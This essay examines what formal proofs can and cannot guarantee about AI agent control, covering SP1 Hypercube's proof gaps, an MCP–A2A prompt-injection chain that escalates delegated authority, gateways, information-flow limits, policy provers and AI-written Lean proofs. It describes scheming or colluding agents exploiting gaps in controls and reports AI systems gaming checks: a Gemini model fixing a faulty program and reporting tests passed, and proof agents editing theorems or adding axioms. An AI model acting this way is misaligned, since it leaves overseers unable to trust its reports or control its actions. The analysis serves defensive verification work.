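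SP1 Hypercube, from the company Succinct, is a virtual machine that runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. Others can check this proof instead of rerunning the program. For each instruction, SP1 has a set of equations, called constraints, that a correct step should satisfy. If the constraints accept a wrong step, someone could prove a false result, so Succinct and the security firm Nethermind set out to verify the constraints in Lean.

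In an October 2025 announcement, "the correctness of the entire core" of SP1 Hypercube, covering 62 instructions, was described as verified. Gunton compared this claim with the published Lean code and found complete, correct proofs for 51 of the 62 instructions (*On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, review on the Ethereum Foundation's website, 2026).

| Instructions | Number | Problem |
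|---|---|---|
| LUI, AUIPC, LD | 3 | There was no theorem |
| LB, LBU | 2 | The proof depended on an unfinished step |
| LH, LHU, LW, LWU | 4 | The proof was unfinished and the specification was wrong |
| SLTI | 1 | The theorem's conditions contradicted each other |
| JALR | 1 | The theorem excluded some valid inputs |

The proofs could be left unfinished because Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing step. The incorrect specifications described instructions that should load two or four bytes from memory as loading only one. Finishing those proofs would have shown only that SP1 matched the incorrect specifications.

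The SLTI instruction compares two numbers. Because of a copying error, its theorem had one condition requiring a value to be 0 and another requiring the same value to be 1. No case meets both, so the theorem was true without establishing anything about SP1, and Lean accepted it. SP1 turned out to implement the instruction correctly, but Lean would have kept accepting the theorem even if someone had later introduced an error into that implementation.

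The JALR instruction adds two numbers to compute the address the program jumps to. The official specification requires the processor to set the last binary digit of the sum to zero before jumping. SP1 left this step out. If the sum is 1,001, for example, the specification requires a jump to address 1,000. SP1 kept 1,001 and crashed because it is not divisible by 4. The theorem did not reveal the error because it applies only when the sum is divisible by 4. According to a comment in the Lean code, nobody had yet proved this condition.

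A standard set of tests exposed the bug. SP1 passed 62 of the 64 tests, failing the one for JALR and one for an instruction that SP1 has never implemented. Comparing SP1's parts with one another would not have revealed the bug, because they all had the same error.

Gunton points out that the JALR bug was outside the stated scope of the proofs, which covered only soundness:

the constraints accept a step ⇒ the step is correct.

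The bug violates completeness, the converse property, which requires the constraints to accept every correct step. It could stop an honest user from proving a true result, but it could not make a false result look true. Compilers rarely produce the jumps that trigger the bug, and Succinct fixed it promptly after learning of it.

Both soundness and completeness matter for a control protocol. Soundness would mean that a gateway never makes an unapproved payment, so a gateway that refuses everything is sound. Completeness would mean, among other things, that the gateway acts on every valid revocation. If an unusual but valid revocation crashed the program handling it, the agent might keep its access even though the soundness theorem was true.

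A condition like the one in the JALR theorem would also be more dangerous in a gateway, because an adversarial agent could look for the excluded case, which an honest programmer would rarely meet by accident. If a theorem about a gateway holds only for requests of a certain form, and no code enforces that form, the theorem in effect assumes that the agent cooperates.

The SP1 proofs also treated each instruction separately. Proving that a whole program runs correctly requires further arguments about memory and about how the parts of SP1 fit together. The announcement listed these as unverified assumptions. Gunton credits Succinct for that but still finds significant misleading statements in the announcement. The published proofs did not record which version of SP1 they described, so users could not tell whether the proofs applied to the version they were running.

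Some of these faults are now easier to find. After the JALR discovery, Alex Hicks had an AI agent list every theorem with its conditions and judge whether they were reasonable. This exposed the contradictory conditions and the wrong specifications. Gunton recommends stating a few theorems about the whole system instead of many about its parts, and rebuilding the proofs after every relevant code change.

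The other dispute was about cryptographic libraries. In *Verification Theatre* (2026), Nadim Kobeissi argued that libraries promoted as formally verified can give users false assurance, and developers of the libraries replied. Such disagreements are likely as long as one label covers a whole library, because a library often contains several versions of the same algorithm, each tuned for a different processor, and a proof of one version does not cover the others. PQShield's work, for instance, concerns a single routine in a version that uses a particular set of fast processor instructions. The label "formally verified" would be much more informative if developers listed the functions, processors and properties their proofs cover.

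### Proved parts in a joined system

Even a proof that reaches the machine code of one component may not cover the rest of the system. Agents commonly use one protocol to call tools and another to give tasks to other agents. The software that connects the two protocols, often called a bridge, may belong to neither.

A theorem about a component has the form "if the assumption A holds, the guarantee G holds". Suppose that two teams prove

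A₁ ⇒ G₁ for a protocol that calls tools, and A₂ ⇒ G₂ for a protocol that delegates tasks.

Suppose G₁ is the guarantee that text from a tool arrives unaltered, and A₂ is the assumption that the coordinating program delegates only what the owner wants. Both theorems remain true when someone connects the protocols, but G₂ follows only if A₂ is true in the combined system, and neither team has proved that. If the coordinating program follows instructions in text from a tool, that text can make A₂ false even when it arrives unaltered. The owner therefore has no guarantee of G₂, even though each team did its work correctly.

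Cryptographers have long studied how two protocols that are secure separately can become insecure when they share a key, because one may accept a message that a party signed for the other. Universal composability, the framework behind MAGIQ's proof, addresses this problem with theorems that still hold when a protocol is combined with others, provided that the protocols interact only in ways the framework describes. These theorems help with keys and messages, but they don't cover what an agent will do after reading a message.

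Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, looked for such failures in real agent protocols. They built TLA+ models of five protocol combinations and checked 21 properties they thought should still hold once the protocols were connected. The model checker found violations of 20. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, a larger study by Zheng, Zhang and three other researchers, covered eight combinations and found violations of 30 of 43 properties.

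Both studies include a combination of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A), which lets agents delegate tasks. The violation has four stages.

1. A tool returns text that contains instructions from an attacker.
2. The bridge passes the text on as part of a task, without treating it as untrusted.
3. An agent on the A2A side ends up with more authority than its original grant.
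4. Neither protocol's log contains the whole sequence, because the bridge is outside both.

The model checker was testing a simple condition in the third stage. In Zheng and Zhang's version, if agent A delegates to agent B, then

the capabilities B receives from A ⊆ the capabilities A originally had.

Every message in such a sequence can be valid on its own. A check of MCP alone would reveal no problem with the agents' authority, because MCP does not model delegation, and a check of A2A alone would not trace the extra authority back to a tool.

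Both protocols in the example already had relevant weaknesses, so it is not a pure case of two safe protocols becoming unsafe together. MCP's specification requires servers to clean up tool outputs, but its reference software did not, and five test attacks passed through unchanged. A2A's specification does not limit what an agent may delegate further. Fixing either weakness might well break the sequence. The combined model added the path from one weakness to the other, which separate studies would not have shown.

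Suppose one protocol asks the owner for consent before every sensitive action, and another can perform the same action without asking. The first protocol may satisfy its rule, since it obtains consent for every action it performs, but a bridge can avoid the question by sending the action through the second. Identity checks don't solve the problem, because knowing who sent a message does not establish that its content is safe or that the sender may delegate a task. The larger study still found violations in both combinations that included the Agent Network Protocol, which has strong identity checks.

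The 20 and the 30 don't measure how often real deployments fail. The researchers chose the properties themselves, and some go beyond anything the protocols promise. The models were also small: *AgentRFC*'s had two or three agents and two capabilities. The larger study tested software for only two of its eight combinations, and MCP with A2A was not one of them, so the study found that violation only in a model. The two studies also share authors and much of their method, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

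The larger study's findings about responsibility are probably more useful to an overseer than its totals. Of the controls traced in the study, only one security-relevant control had both an owner in the specification and enforcement in the software. No protocol was responsible for the bridge. A company that connects two verified protocols should therefore assume that it owns the bridge and must state and check what the bridge may pass from one side to the other.

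A verified gateway avoids part of this difficulty, because it enforces the owner's payment rule no matter how many protocols and bridges helped produce a request. But if two verified gateways each limit payments to a supplier to $200 a day, an agent that can use both can pay that supplier $400 a day. If the owner meant $200 in total, neither gateway enforces her limit, even though both theorems are true.

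## Whether the proved property is the one that matters

Suppose the owner of the payment agent has met every condition discussed so far. Her model treats the agent as dishonest, the agent has no route to the bank except the gateway, and a proof covers the gateway's compiled code. To save time, she has signed a standing approval for payments of up to $200 to any supplier on her list. The agent then asks the gateway to pay $180 to Marlow Cleaning, a company on the list, for work that nobody did. The gateway makes the payment because the standing approval covers it, and every theorem about the gateway still holds.

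The agent was authorized to make this harmful payment, which the owner would have refused if she had known the facts. A theorem that rules out unauthorized actions protects her only as far as the permissions match what she wants.

### Two requests that look the same

| Request | What happened | Gateway's decision |
|---|---|---|
| $180 to a company that is not on the list | No work done | Refuses |
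| $450 to Marlow Cleaning | Office cleaned | Refuses, although the owner owes the money |
| $180 to Marlow Cleaning | Office cleaned | Pays |
| $180 to Marlow Cleaning | No work done | Pays |

Let v(r) be everything the gateway can check about a request r, such as the payee, the amount, the signatures and the gateway's own records. If v(r₁) = v(r₂), any policy written in those terms allows both requests or refuses both. The last two rows of the table are such a pair, so a better proof or program can't distinguish them unless the owner gives the gateway more information.

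She could require a delivery record for each payment, which would separate the two rows if whoever writes the record is honest. If the agent writes it, she has gained nothing, and if a second agent writes it, she depends on the two agents not colluding.

The theorem about PocketFlow has the same limit by design, because Moon and Varshney exclude properties that depend on what the agent's words mean. A cap on requests, like the one in SAGA, limits how often the agent can make a bad payment but cannot identify the bad ones. *Bounded Agents* calls this limit the alignment boundary. Its system controls what authority an agent can use and in what combinations, but "not whether a single authorized action is the right one".

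### Signed reports of false results

Some protocols record both what authority an agent had and how the agent used it. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which carries permissions in a token that grows as agents pass work along.

1. The person who starts the work signs the first block. It sets the permitted actions, a budget, an expiry time and the number of times agents may delegate further.
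2. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block, which names the next agent, narrows the permissions and describes the purpose of the delegation. Verification fails if the block widens any permission.
3. The agent that does the work may add a completion block with a hash of the result, its verification status and its cost.

Prakash lists five questions that a finished token answers: who authorized the action, which agents passed it on, what limits applied, what the outcome was, and whether anyone verified the outcome independently. Signatures are good evidence for the first three, but for the outcome they establish only what the agent reported. If the agent hashes and signs the statement "Marlow cleaned the office on Tuesday", nobody can later change the statement without being detected, but it may still be false. The purpose stated in a delegation block has the same weakness, because software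 can check that the text is present but not whether it is sincere.

AIP rejected all 600 attack attempts in Prakash's tests, which included attempts to delegate too deeply and to evade the audit record. Those attempts violate the protocol, but two agents can collude without violating it if they stay within their permissions, and every block they sign is valid. If a purchasing agent confirms a delivery that never came and a payment agent pays for it, the token accurately records that both had authority to act.

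One weakness of the completion block is that the agent signs it. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) assigns signing to the deployer, the service that hosts the agent. The deployer's software hashes each output and signs the record, and the agent never holds the signing key. An investigator can then establish which deployer released a particular text, even if the agent is hostile.

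Liu and Yu's design also protects the record of who delegated to whom. In a simpler scheme, only the receiving deployer signs the link to the deployer that gave it work. Someone who steals the receiver's key can then claim to have worked for any deployer whose records are visible. Liu and Yu require both deployers to sign the link, so a thief needs both keys to forge it. Their threat model excludes collusion between the two deployers. In a cloud test, all 1,000 valid delegation paths passed verification.

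Liu and Yu state that a valid signature does not show that an output is safe or correct. If an attacker steers the agent into writing something harmful, the deployer's software signs that too. The signature gives the owner evidence after the event, which makes it harder for a company to disown what its agent wrote.

### What a signed approval proves

The owner could withdraw her standing approval and sign for each payment herself. A formal model would then represent her as a rule that receives a request p, produces sign(p, sk_owner) and records the event Approved(p). The rule has no step for reading the invoice, so the theorem that every executed payment had an earlier approval would hold even if she signed everything unread.

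A modeller could add an event Understood(p) and let the owner sign only after it occurs. That would assume the difficult part instead of proving it, because no cryptographic check can establish that the owner understood p.

A signature can be valid even when the signer saw something other than what they signed. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit after altering the web page on which its staff reviewed transfers. The page displayed a routine transfer while the staff signed a different transaction. A separate trusted device that displays exactly what it signs would prevent this, and a formal model can include one. The device would not help the owner if the agent has lied about why the money is due, because the payee and amount on the screen would still be correct.

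Formal methods can still make sure that the approval step happens. *Bounded Agents* points out that a model can ignore an instruction in its prompt, such as "always ask before deleting". In its system, a separate program refuses any high-impact action that lacks a valid approval token. A scheming agent then has to deceive a person, which is harder than ignoring an instruction but may not be very hard if that person approves hundreds of requests a day.

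Some tools reduce the burden by letting an AI classifier decide which actions need a person. Tallam cites a test of Claude Code's permission system on deliberately ambiguous cases, in which the classifier missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. In the same test, 36.8% of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because the agent made the change by editing a file. This bypass is a failure of complete mediation, which a proof about the gateway could help to prevent. The classifier's misses are failures of judgement in ambiguous cases, where a formal rule is hardest to write.

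### Narrower authority

Defenders of formal limits reply that the owner can narrow an agent's permissions so that fewer harmful actions remain authorized. An agent allowed to pay one invoice can do much less harm with that permission than one allowed to pay every supplier.

*Bounded Agents* makes this precise. An agent's scope S has four parts: the resources R it may use, the types of action A it may take, the classes of data D it may handle, and the combinations of actions X it must not perform. When one agent delegates to another, software outside both models combines the first agent's scope with the scope of the second agent's role:

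S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

Permissions can only shrink, because the helper keeps only what both scopes allow, and prohibitions can only accumulate.

The system also tries to limit the damage that each agent could do. The operator gives each resource r a number blast(r) between 0 and 1, and each session a ceiling. An agent can reach r only if r is in its scope and

blast(r) ≤ ceiling − amount already used.

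Suppose the ceiling is 0.6 and the session has used 0.2. A helper can reach a mailing list rated 0.1 but not a bank account rated 0.5, because only 0.4 remains. The theorem is that delegation never enlarges the set of resources that can be reached. It depends on each helper inheriting the amount its parent has used, but not on the ratings being sensible. If the operator had rated the bank account 0.3, the helper could reach it and the theorem would still hold.

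A further check compares each action with the declared task. Before the session starts, the person who opens it lists the resources and actions the task needs, and the model cannot change the list. In the payment example, the owner could declare the task as paying Hartley Paper and nobody else. The agent could not then pay Marlow in that session, even though Marlow is on her general list.

The tests of this system assumed a fully compromised model. The evaluation software let the agent make one legitimate tool call and then inserted the attack call itself, so the results do not depend on a model's ability to resist manipulation. The check against the declared task reduced the success rate from 38.6% to 4.0% for attacks classed as destruction and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation. It also made the agents considerably less useful, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 points in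 the other, across 949 combinations of a task and an attack.

These numbers probably overstate how well the check defends against a scheming agent. The inserted calls came from benchmarks, and the benchmark designers had not tailored them to the declared task. An agent with its own aims could wait for a task that includes the action it wants. For example, if the owner opens a session to pay Marlow, the false cleaning bill is within the declared task.

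### Limits on combinations of actions

Harm can also come from several actions that are each acceptable. An agent that is allowed to read confidential contracts and to email outsiders can leak a contract by doing both, and checking each action separately would not reveal the leak. Tallam describes a related problem that can occur without anyone attacking the system. One agent is allowed to read dataset X, another is allowed to read dataset Y, and a third merges their results into an answer that reveals something neither dataset contains alone.

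It also works as a deliberate attack. Tallam describes a technique that splits a legitimate request into subtasks that are individually harmless but together violate the security policy, and reports a success rate of 71% across 14 business scenarios. In another study, agents with web search identified people from anonymized interviews through a series of searches that each looked innocent.

*Bounded Agents* uses a list of forbidden combinations and a record of every action taken in the session. If the list pairs reading a confidential document with sending a message outside, an agent that has done the first can no longer do the second in that session. The list can also include longer sequences. The paper's Composition Soundness theorem shows that, under two conditions, no sequence of admitted actions produces a forbidden outcome.

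The first condition, which engineers know how to meet, is that the system admits actions one at a time. If it checked the reading and the sending at the same moment, each check would use a history that did not yet include the other action, so both would pass.

The other condition, a complete list of forbidden combinations, is much harder to meet. With 40 types of action there are 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and the operator has to know which of them are dangerous. The theorem also treats all actions of one type alike. Reading a supplier's contract and then emailing that supplier may leak information or may be what the task requires, so the operator must either forbid some useful work or permit some leaks.

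The method works well when a combination is clearly dangerous. On the AgentDojo benchmark, between 75% and 100% of attempts to steal data succeeded without the system, depending on the domain, and none succeeded with it. The system also blocked all 544 data-stealing cases in another benchmark, InjecAgent. But the guarantee ends with the session, so it does not cover an agent that reads the contract in one session and sends its contents in another.

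### Two runs with different invoices

Information-flow guarantees restrict what may influence what, through any number of steps, so they don't require a list of combinations. The strongest common form is noninterference, which compares two runs, as the seL4 confidentiality proof does. For protection against planted instructions, the two runs have the same trusted input but different untrusted input.

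Let h be the owner's instruction, let u and u′ be two versions of an email from a supplier, and let pay(h, u) be the payments that result. Noninterference requires that

for all h, u and u′: pay(h, u) = pay(h, u′).

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's instruction | Pay Hartley Paper $180 | Pay Hartley Paper $180 |
| Text in the email | Thanks for the order | Instructions to pay Marlow instead |
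| Payment by an honest agent that ignores the email | Hartley, $180 | Hartley, $180 |
| Payment by an agent that the email hijacks | Hartley, $180 | Marlow, $180 |
| Payment by an agent that already intends to pay Marlow | Marlow, $180 | Marlow, $180 |

The hijacked agent violates the property because its payments differ between the two runs. The agent in the last row satisfies the property even though its payment is wrong in both runs, because the email did not influence the payment. This kind of noninterference protects the owner from people who write to her agent but offers little protection from the agent itself.

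Secrecy requires that outsiders observe the same thing in two runs that differ in a confidential value. A scheming agent violates this rule if it reads a contract price and sends outsiders a message that depends on the price, whatever its reasons. A mechanism that enforces the rule from outside the model therefore limits a dishonest agent as well as a hijacked one.

Strict noninterference is often too strong. If the owner writes "pay the attached invoice", the amount has to come from the email, so the email must influence the payment. Practical systems permit some information flows and check them.

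CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, does this with two models. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads emails and other untrusted text and extracts values such as an amount, but it cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks these labels against a policy before every tool call. Text in an email can change the amount but cannot add a step to the program. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

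CaMeL treats the data as untrusted, and also the second model once it has read that data, but it relies on the planning model to turn the user's request into a faithful program. If the planning model is the schemer, it can write a program that pays Marlow without ever reading an email. The interpreter would still apply its policy to the payment, so the owner would have only the protection of an ordinary gateway rule.

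In 2026, Zac Garby, Andrew Gordon and David Sands published the LLMbda calculus, which Tallam describes as a small programming language that includes calls to language models and tracks labels on data as a program runs. They proved a general noninterference theorem for it, covering both integrity and confidentiality. The theorem is termination-insensitive, which means that it compares only runs that finish. A program could still reveal a secret by running forever when the secret has one value and stopping when it has another.

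A theorem of this form does not need to assume that the planner model has good aims, because the labels apply to the inputs and outputs of model calls. But the theorem compares two runs of the same model, so the case in the last row of the table remains possible. For an overseer who suspects the planner, the theorem's confidentiality guarantee is more useful than its integrity guarantee.

Tether enforces a cautious secrecy rule on a real agent without trusting its planner. Sistla and colleagues give the agent's whole working memory one confidentiality label, which starts at the lowest level, Public. When the agent reads a file with a higher label, the memory's label rises to match. After the agent reads a Sensitive contract, a rule in their sample policy blocks uploads to any unapproved site, even of public files, because the agent might have hidden something in its request. Copying the contract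 to another folder does not raise the label, because the contents never reach the model.

Their Lean proofs concern single runs, so they do not establish noninterference, but they cover an agent that chooses its commands with full knowledge of the policy. A false report to the owner breaks no secrecy rule in any of these systems, because the owner is allowed to read everything.

### What a proof over a policy buys

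All of these limits depend on a policy, and policies change. An agent on a long job may find it needs access to another site and propose a new rule. A person then has to judge the rule, often from the agent's own explanation.

In *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, Watson (2026) argues that this kind of permission review fails at the scale of agents. Watson works on OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for running agents, and draws on earlier proofs about access policies at Amazon Web Services. The method translates a whole policy into logic and passes it to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. According to NVIDIA, the policy prover checks that the permissions it models, including any access that outside service providers add, stay within boundaries the operator sets.

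In a containment query, the prover looks for a request r such that

Proposed(r) is true and Boundary(r) is false.

If no such request exists, every request that the proposed policy allows is within the boundary. Otherwise, the solver returns one such request as an example. Suppose the owner's boundary is $200 per payment, and the agent proposes a rule that exempts refunds. The solver could return a $5,000 refund to Marlow. The owner can judge that example much more easily than the wording of the rule, and the example does not depend on the agent's account of why it needs the change. This helps the owner understand what they are approving.

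Other companies are building similar tools. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces formal verification for CEL, a language for writing policies. Google is concerned that an AI agent may write a policy that passes every existing test but fails on untested inputs. A proof covers those inputs, but only if someone has stated the right property.

OpenShell is now adopting Cedar, the authorization language from Amazon Web Services. One reason Raman (2026) gives in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* is that comparing Cedar policies is decidable, meaning an algorithm can always determine whether one policy allows something another does not. Another is that Cedar offers a path to temporal policies, which concern the order of actions. Such a policy could forbid the agent from sending outside messages after it has read a contract.

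Watson asks what a proof over a policy establishes. In the payment example, it establishes only that no change has given the agent more authority than the maximum the owner set. The proof covers every possible request, not just the few she would have thought to try. The $180 payment to Marlow was already within that maximum, so a containment query would not flag it.

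## When an AI writes the specification and the proof

An owner who checks a proposed rule with a policy prover still relies on a boundary she set herself. But in larger projects, AI systems now write the program, much of the specification and nearly all of the proof. No team could read all the proofs Claude has written for open-source libraries, for example. If the payment agent, or another copy of the same model, wrote the proof that the gateway is safe, the owner would be relying on the same model she is worried about.

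### Accepting a proof from an untrusted author

Lean handles untrusted authors with its kernel, a small program that checks finished proofs. An author may find a proof by any method, including guesswork, but the proof must spell out every step, and each step must follow by one of a fixed set of logical rules. The kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails.

Let S be the statement to prove. The kernel is sound if

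for every file p: the kernel accepts p as a proof of S ⇒ S follows from the axioms and definitions.

This covers every possible file, much as the containment theorem covers every sequence of actions. The author's honesty therefore doesn't matter, but four other things still do.

- **The kernel.** It has to be sound, and like any program it can have bugs.
- **The axioms.** Lean accepts these statements without proof. An author who adds the axiom "the gateway never makes an unapproved payment" can prove the gateway safe in one step.
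- **The definitions.** "Approved" has to mean that the owner signed, not merely that a field contains some text.
- **The statement.** S has to be the property that the owner wants.

### Careless proofs and hostile authors

Some proof engineers dispute that formal methods remove the carelessness common in AI-written code. An author can define a concept so badly that the theorem about it becomes trivial. An AI can also replace the program it was supposed to examine with a simpler one. When some of these engineers asked an early version of Gemini to write tests for a deliberately faulty sorting program, it corrected the program and then reported that the tests passed.

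Research on proof agents supports this objection. According to *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026), a failing agent can end its run with a file that compiles but proves nothing. It may leave a placeholder, quietly edit the theorem, or assume the goal as a new axiom.

The engineers also argue that the designers of interactive provers did not have hostile authors in mind. Lean and similar systems let users extend the notation and the automation, and some provers let a user tell the software to accept a step without proof. These features are convenient among colleagues who all want a correct proof, but they are a risk when the author is an AI that gains by appearing to succeed. The checkers also have bugs. In early 2026, the public issue list for Agda, another prover, had 9 open and 74 closed reports about proofs of a contradiction, from which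 any statement follows.

The engineers still see value in formal proof, but they want hardened kernels and better ways to develop and test specifications. Lean's developers have since done a good deal of work on hardening the kernels.

### One false proof that passed two checkers

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean's official kernel accepted it because the kernel lacked a necessary check. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report.

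Lean's recommended tool for suspicious proofs, comparator, compares a submitted proof with a statement fixed beforehand. A few days earlier, Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug with the help of an OpenAI model. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), that bug did not affect checks of "possibly dishonest proofs" with comparator. The notes for the next release, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), acknowledge that the Collatz bug did affect these checks.

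De Moura, who created Lean, concludes that independent checking still works, since it took two separate bugs to defeat it, but that users need current versions of both checkers. That is fair, because an up-to-date nanoda did not have one of the two bugs. But a second checker adds less protection against a hostile author than against accidents. If each of two checkers wrongly accepted one faulty proof in a million, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a trillion. That figure applies to a faulty proof picked at random, whereas a hostile author would search for one that both checkers accept.

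Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. Since October 2026, a single command can recheck a proof with the official kernel and four others (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of the four, con-leche, and proved it consistent, under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one.

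An AI wrote both a proof checker and the proof that the checker can be trusted. The argument is slightly circular because the official kernel checked that proof, and a bug in the kernel could have let a false proof through. Bugs in Lean's compiler could also undermine con-leche, so Breitner used AI to translate it into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

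These checks are fast on ordinary projects. Con-leche checks the 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds. But de Moura warns that the current method of rechecking does not scale to the libraries of over a billion lines that some people now propose.

### Fixing the statement before the agent starts

A sound kernel doesn't stop an author from adding axioms or changing the theorem, but these problems are easier to catch. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on. The reviewers in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* compare that list with the axioms the benchmark allows, as one of five checks. Three of the checks are mechanical, and the other two are for finding proofs that pass those three but are not genuine.

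A stronger precaution is to write the statement first and forbid the agent to change it. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), people wrote contracts stating what each part of two cryptographic libraries should do, and an agent called CryptoProver then supplied the proofs. Automatic gates rejected any change that weakened a claim, enlarged the trusted base or broke another module, and the whole library had to pass verification again against the original contracts. The researchers needed these gates because the agent had produced false successes during the work. They rightly claim only that the gates block "the known cheats".

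Writing the contracts by hand takes effort, so other projects let the agent write the specification and ask a person to review it. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) does this for security software, and a person compares the specification with the published standard. The remaining risk, according to the paper, is a correct proof of a wrong specification. Tests offer only limited protection, because an agent that writes both the code and the tests can build the same mistaken assumption into both.

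How well review works depends on how much there is to read. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. It looks right at first glance, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample, which a mathematician who knows Lean would spot quickly.

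Larger statements are harder to check. The AI company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, which a reviewer could read in 28 hours at 200 lines an hour. Yet the Xena post says its author had not met anybody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list. The post calls the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct.

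This is reasonable for the classification, because an error in a long, exact list would probably make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. The same reasoning works badly for a safety rule. A failed proof can reveal a mistake that makes the rule too strict, but a mistake that makes the rule too weak makes the proof easier.

The checker also does not verify the author's English description of the theorem. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that Lean code existed could easily assume so.

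Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof concerning the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof, so it gives no assurance about the written argument. They also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result rules out a perfect automatic translator, but an owner with a short policy can resolve its ambiguities herself, for example by deciding whether "$200 a day" means a calendar day or any 24 hours.

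### A rule about an empty list

A specification is vacuous if every program satisfies it, including an unsafe one. Two lines are enough for an example:

payments_seen = the empty list, at all times

for every payment p in payments_seen: Approved(p)

The second line looks like the gateway's approval rule. It is true because there is no p to check, and it would still be true if the gateway paid every request it received. A kernel correctly accepts the proof. The SP1 theorem was also vacuously true, because its conditions contradicted each other and nothing could satisfy them all.

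Moon and Varshney tested one way to prevent vacuous specifications when they verified PocketFlow. They worried that a language model that could see the code would merely redescribe it in the specification, which the code would then satisfy automatically. Their pipeline therefore derives the safety property behind an information barrier. The language model is given a description of the interface and a trusted template, with fields such as a list of files read, but not the code. A later step builds a model of the code but cannot weaken the property. For comparison, they also ran a version in which the language model had access to the whole repository while writing the property.

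Each specification then had to pass three gates before the final verification.

1. **Resolution.** Dafny has to be able to parse and type-check the specification within 30 seconds.
2. **Vacuity.** The pipeline removes most of the substance from the proof. Dafny has to reject what is left, since a specification that needs no real proof demands nothing.
3. **Discrimination.** A language model introduces a plausible error into the proof file, and Dafny has to reject that too.

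For the workflow that reads files, the template matched what the code did, and the barrier made little difference. The model that had seen the code added some details from it, such as comments that quoted source lines and an extra condition on the history. Neither specification was vacuous.

The template did not match the second workflow, which retrieves documents to answer questions. The model behind the barrier used one of the template's fields as a stand-in for the corresponding field in the workflow, so the safety rule had something to apply to. The model that could see the code identified the mismatch and left the field unused. The field stayed empty in every state the system could reach, so the rule about its contents held vacuously. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification had passed all three gates.

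The gates missed the problem because they test only whether the proof as a whole is vacuous and don't test each safety rule. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every rule applies to something in at least one reachable state. Tamarin users run a similar check when they confirm that their model has at least one successful run.

It is surprising that the model with less information wrote the better specification, and it did so more cheaply, since the version without the barrier used 25% to 56% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). But there were only four runs, and the striking difference appeared in one of the two workflows. The barrier also limits what the author knows, not what it wants. Moon and Varshney state the guarantee as

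MI(P; I | R, θ) = 0,

which means that the property P carries no information about the implementation I beyond what the allowed inputs R and the model's weights θ already determine. A model that had learned PocketFlow's public code in training could still draw on it. And a dishonest model could write a weak property without having seen any code.

### What people reviewed in the Signal proofs

The Signal project used human review for the step that the barrier experiment left to automatic gates. Chaudhuri and colleagues accepted only proofs that matched the approved specification, so an agent would have gained nothing by proving an easier theorem.

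The important question is then how the specification was approved. According to the DeepMind announcement that Schneier quotes, researchers worked with several AI models to turn Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. The agents' own audit of the finished work determined which 1% of the codebase people looked at again. If the codebase means the proof, that 1% is about 65,000 lines, which would take 325 hours to read at the earlier rate.

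If the agents were dishonest, the audit would be the weaker of the two reviews, because the agents choose what people see. Leaving a proof step unmarked does little harm, since the kernel checks it anyway, but failing to mark a misleading definition would matter more. The experts' review of every security goal does not depend on the agents' choice, so it is the better reason to trust the result.

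### Carelessness and sabotage

These failures are not evidence that a model has deliberately sabotaged a specification. Proof agents have left placeholders and edited theorems, but an agent rewarded for finishing could do both without any wider aim. The model that left a field unused may have had no good use for it. Kumar's Collatz file is the most suggestive case, because it matched bugs in two separate checkers. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Breitner hypothesizes that models have become strong enough to find such bugs, which would be evidence of ability but not of an intention to deceive.

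Reviewers would find it hard to tell from the files alone whether an error was deliberate. An empty list looks the same whether the author forgot to fill it or meant to leave it empty. But careless errors turn up all over a specification, whereas a scheming author would put errors where reviewers are least likely to look. A review process that catches most accidental errors could therefore still miss most deliberate ones.

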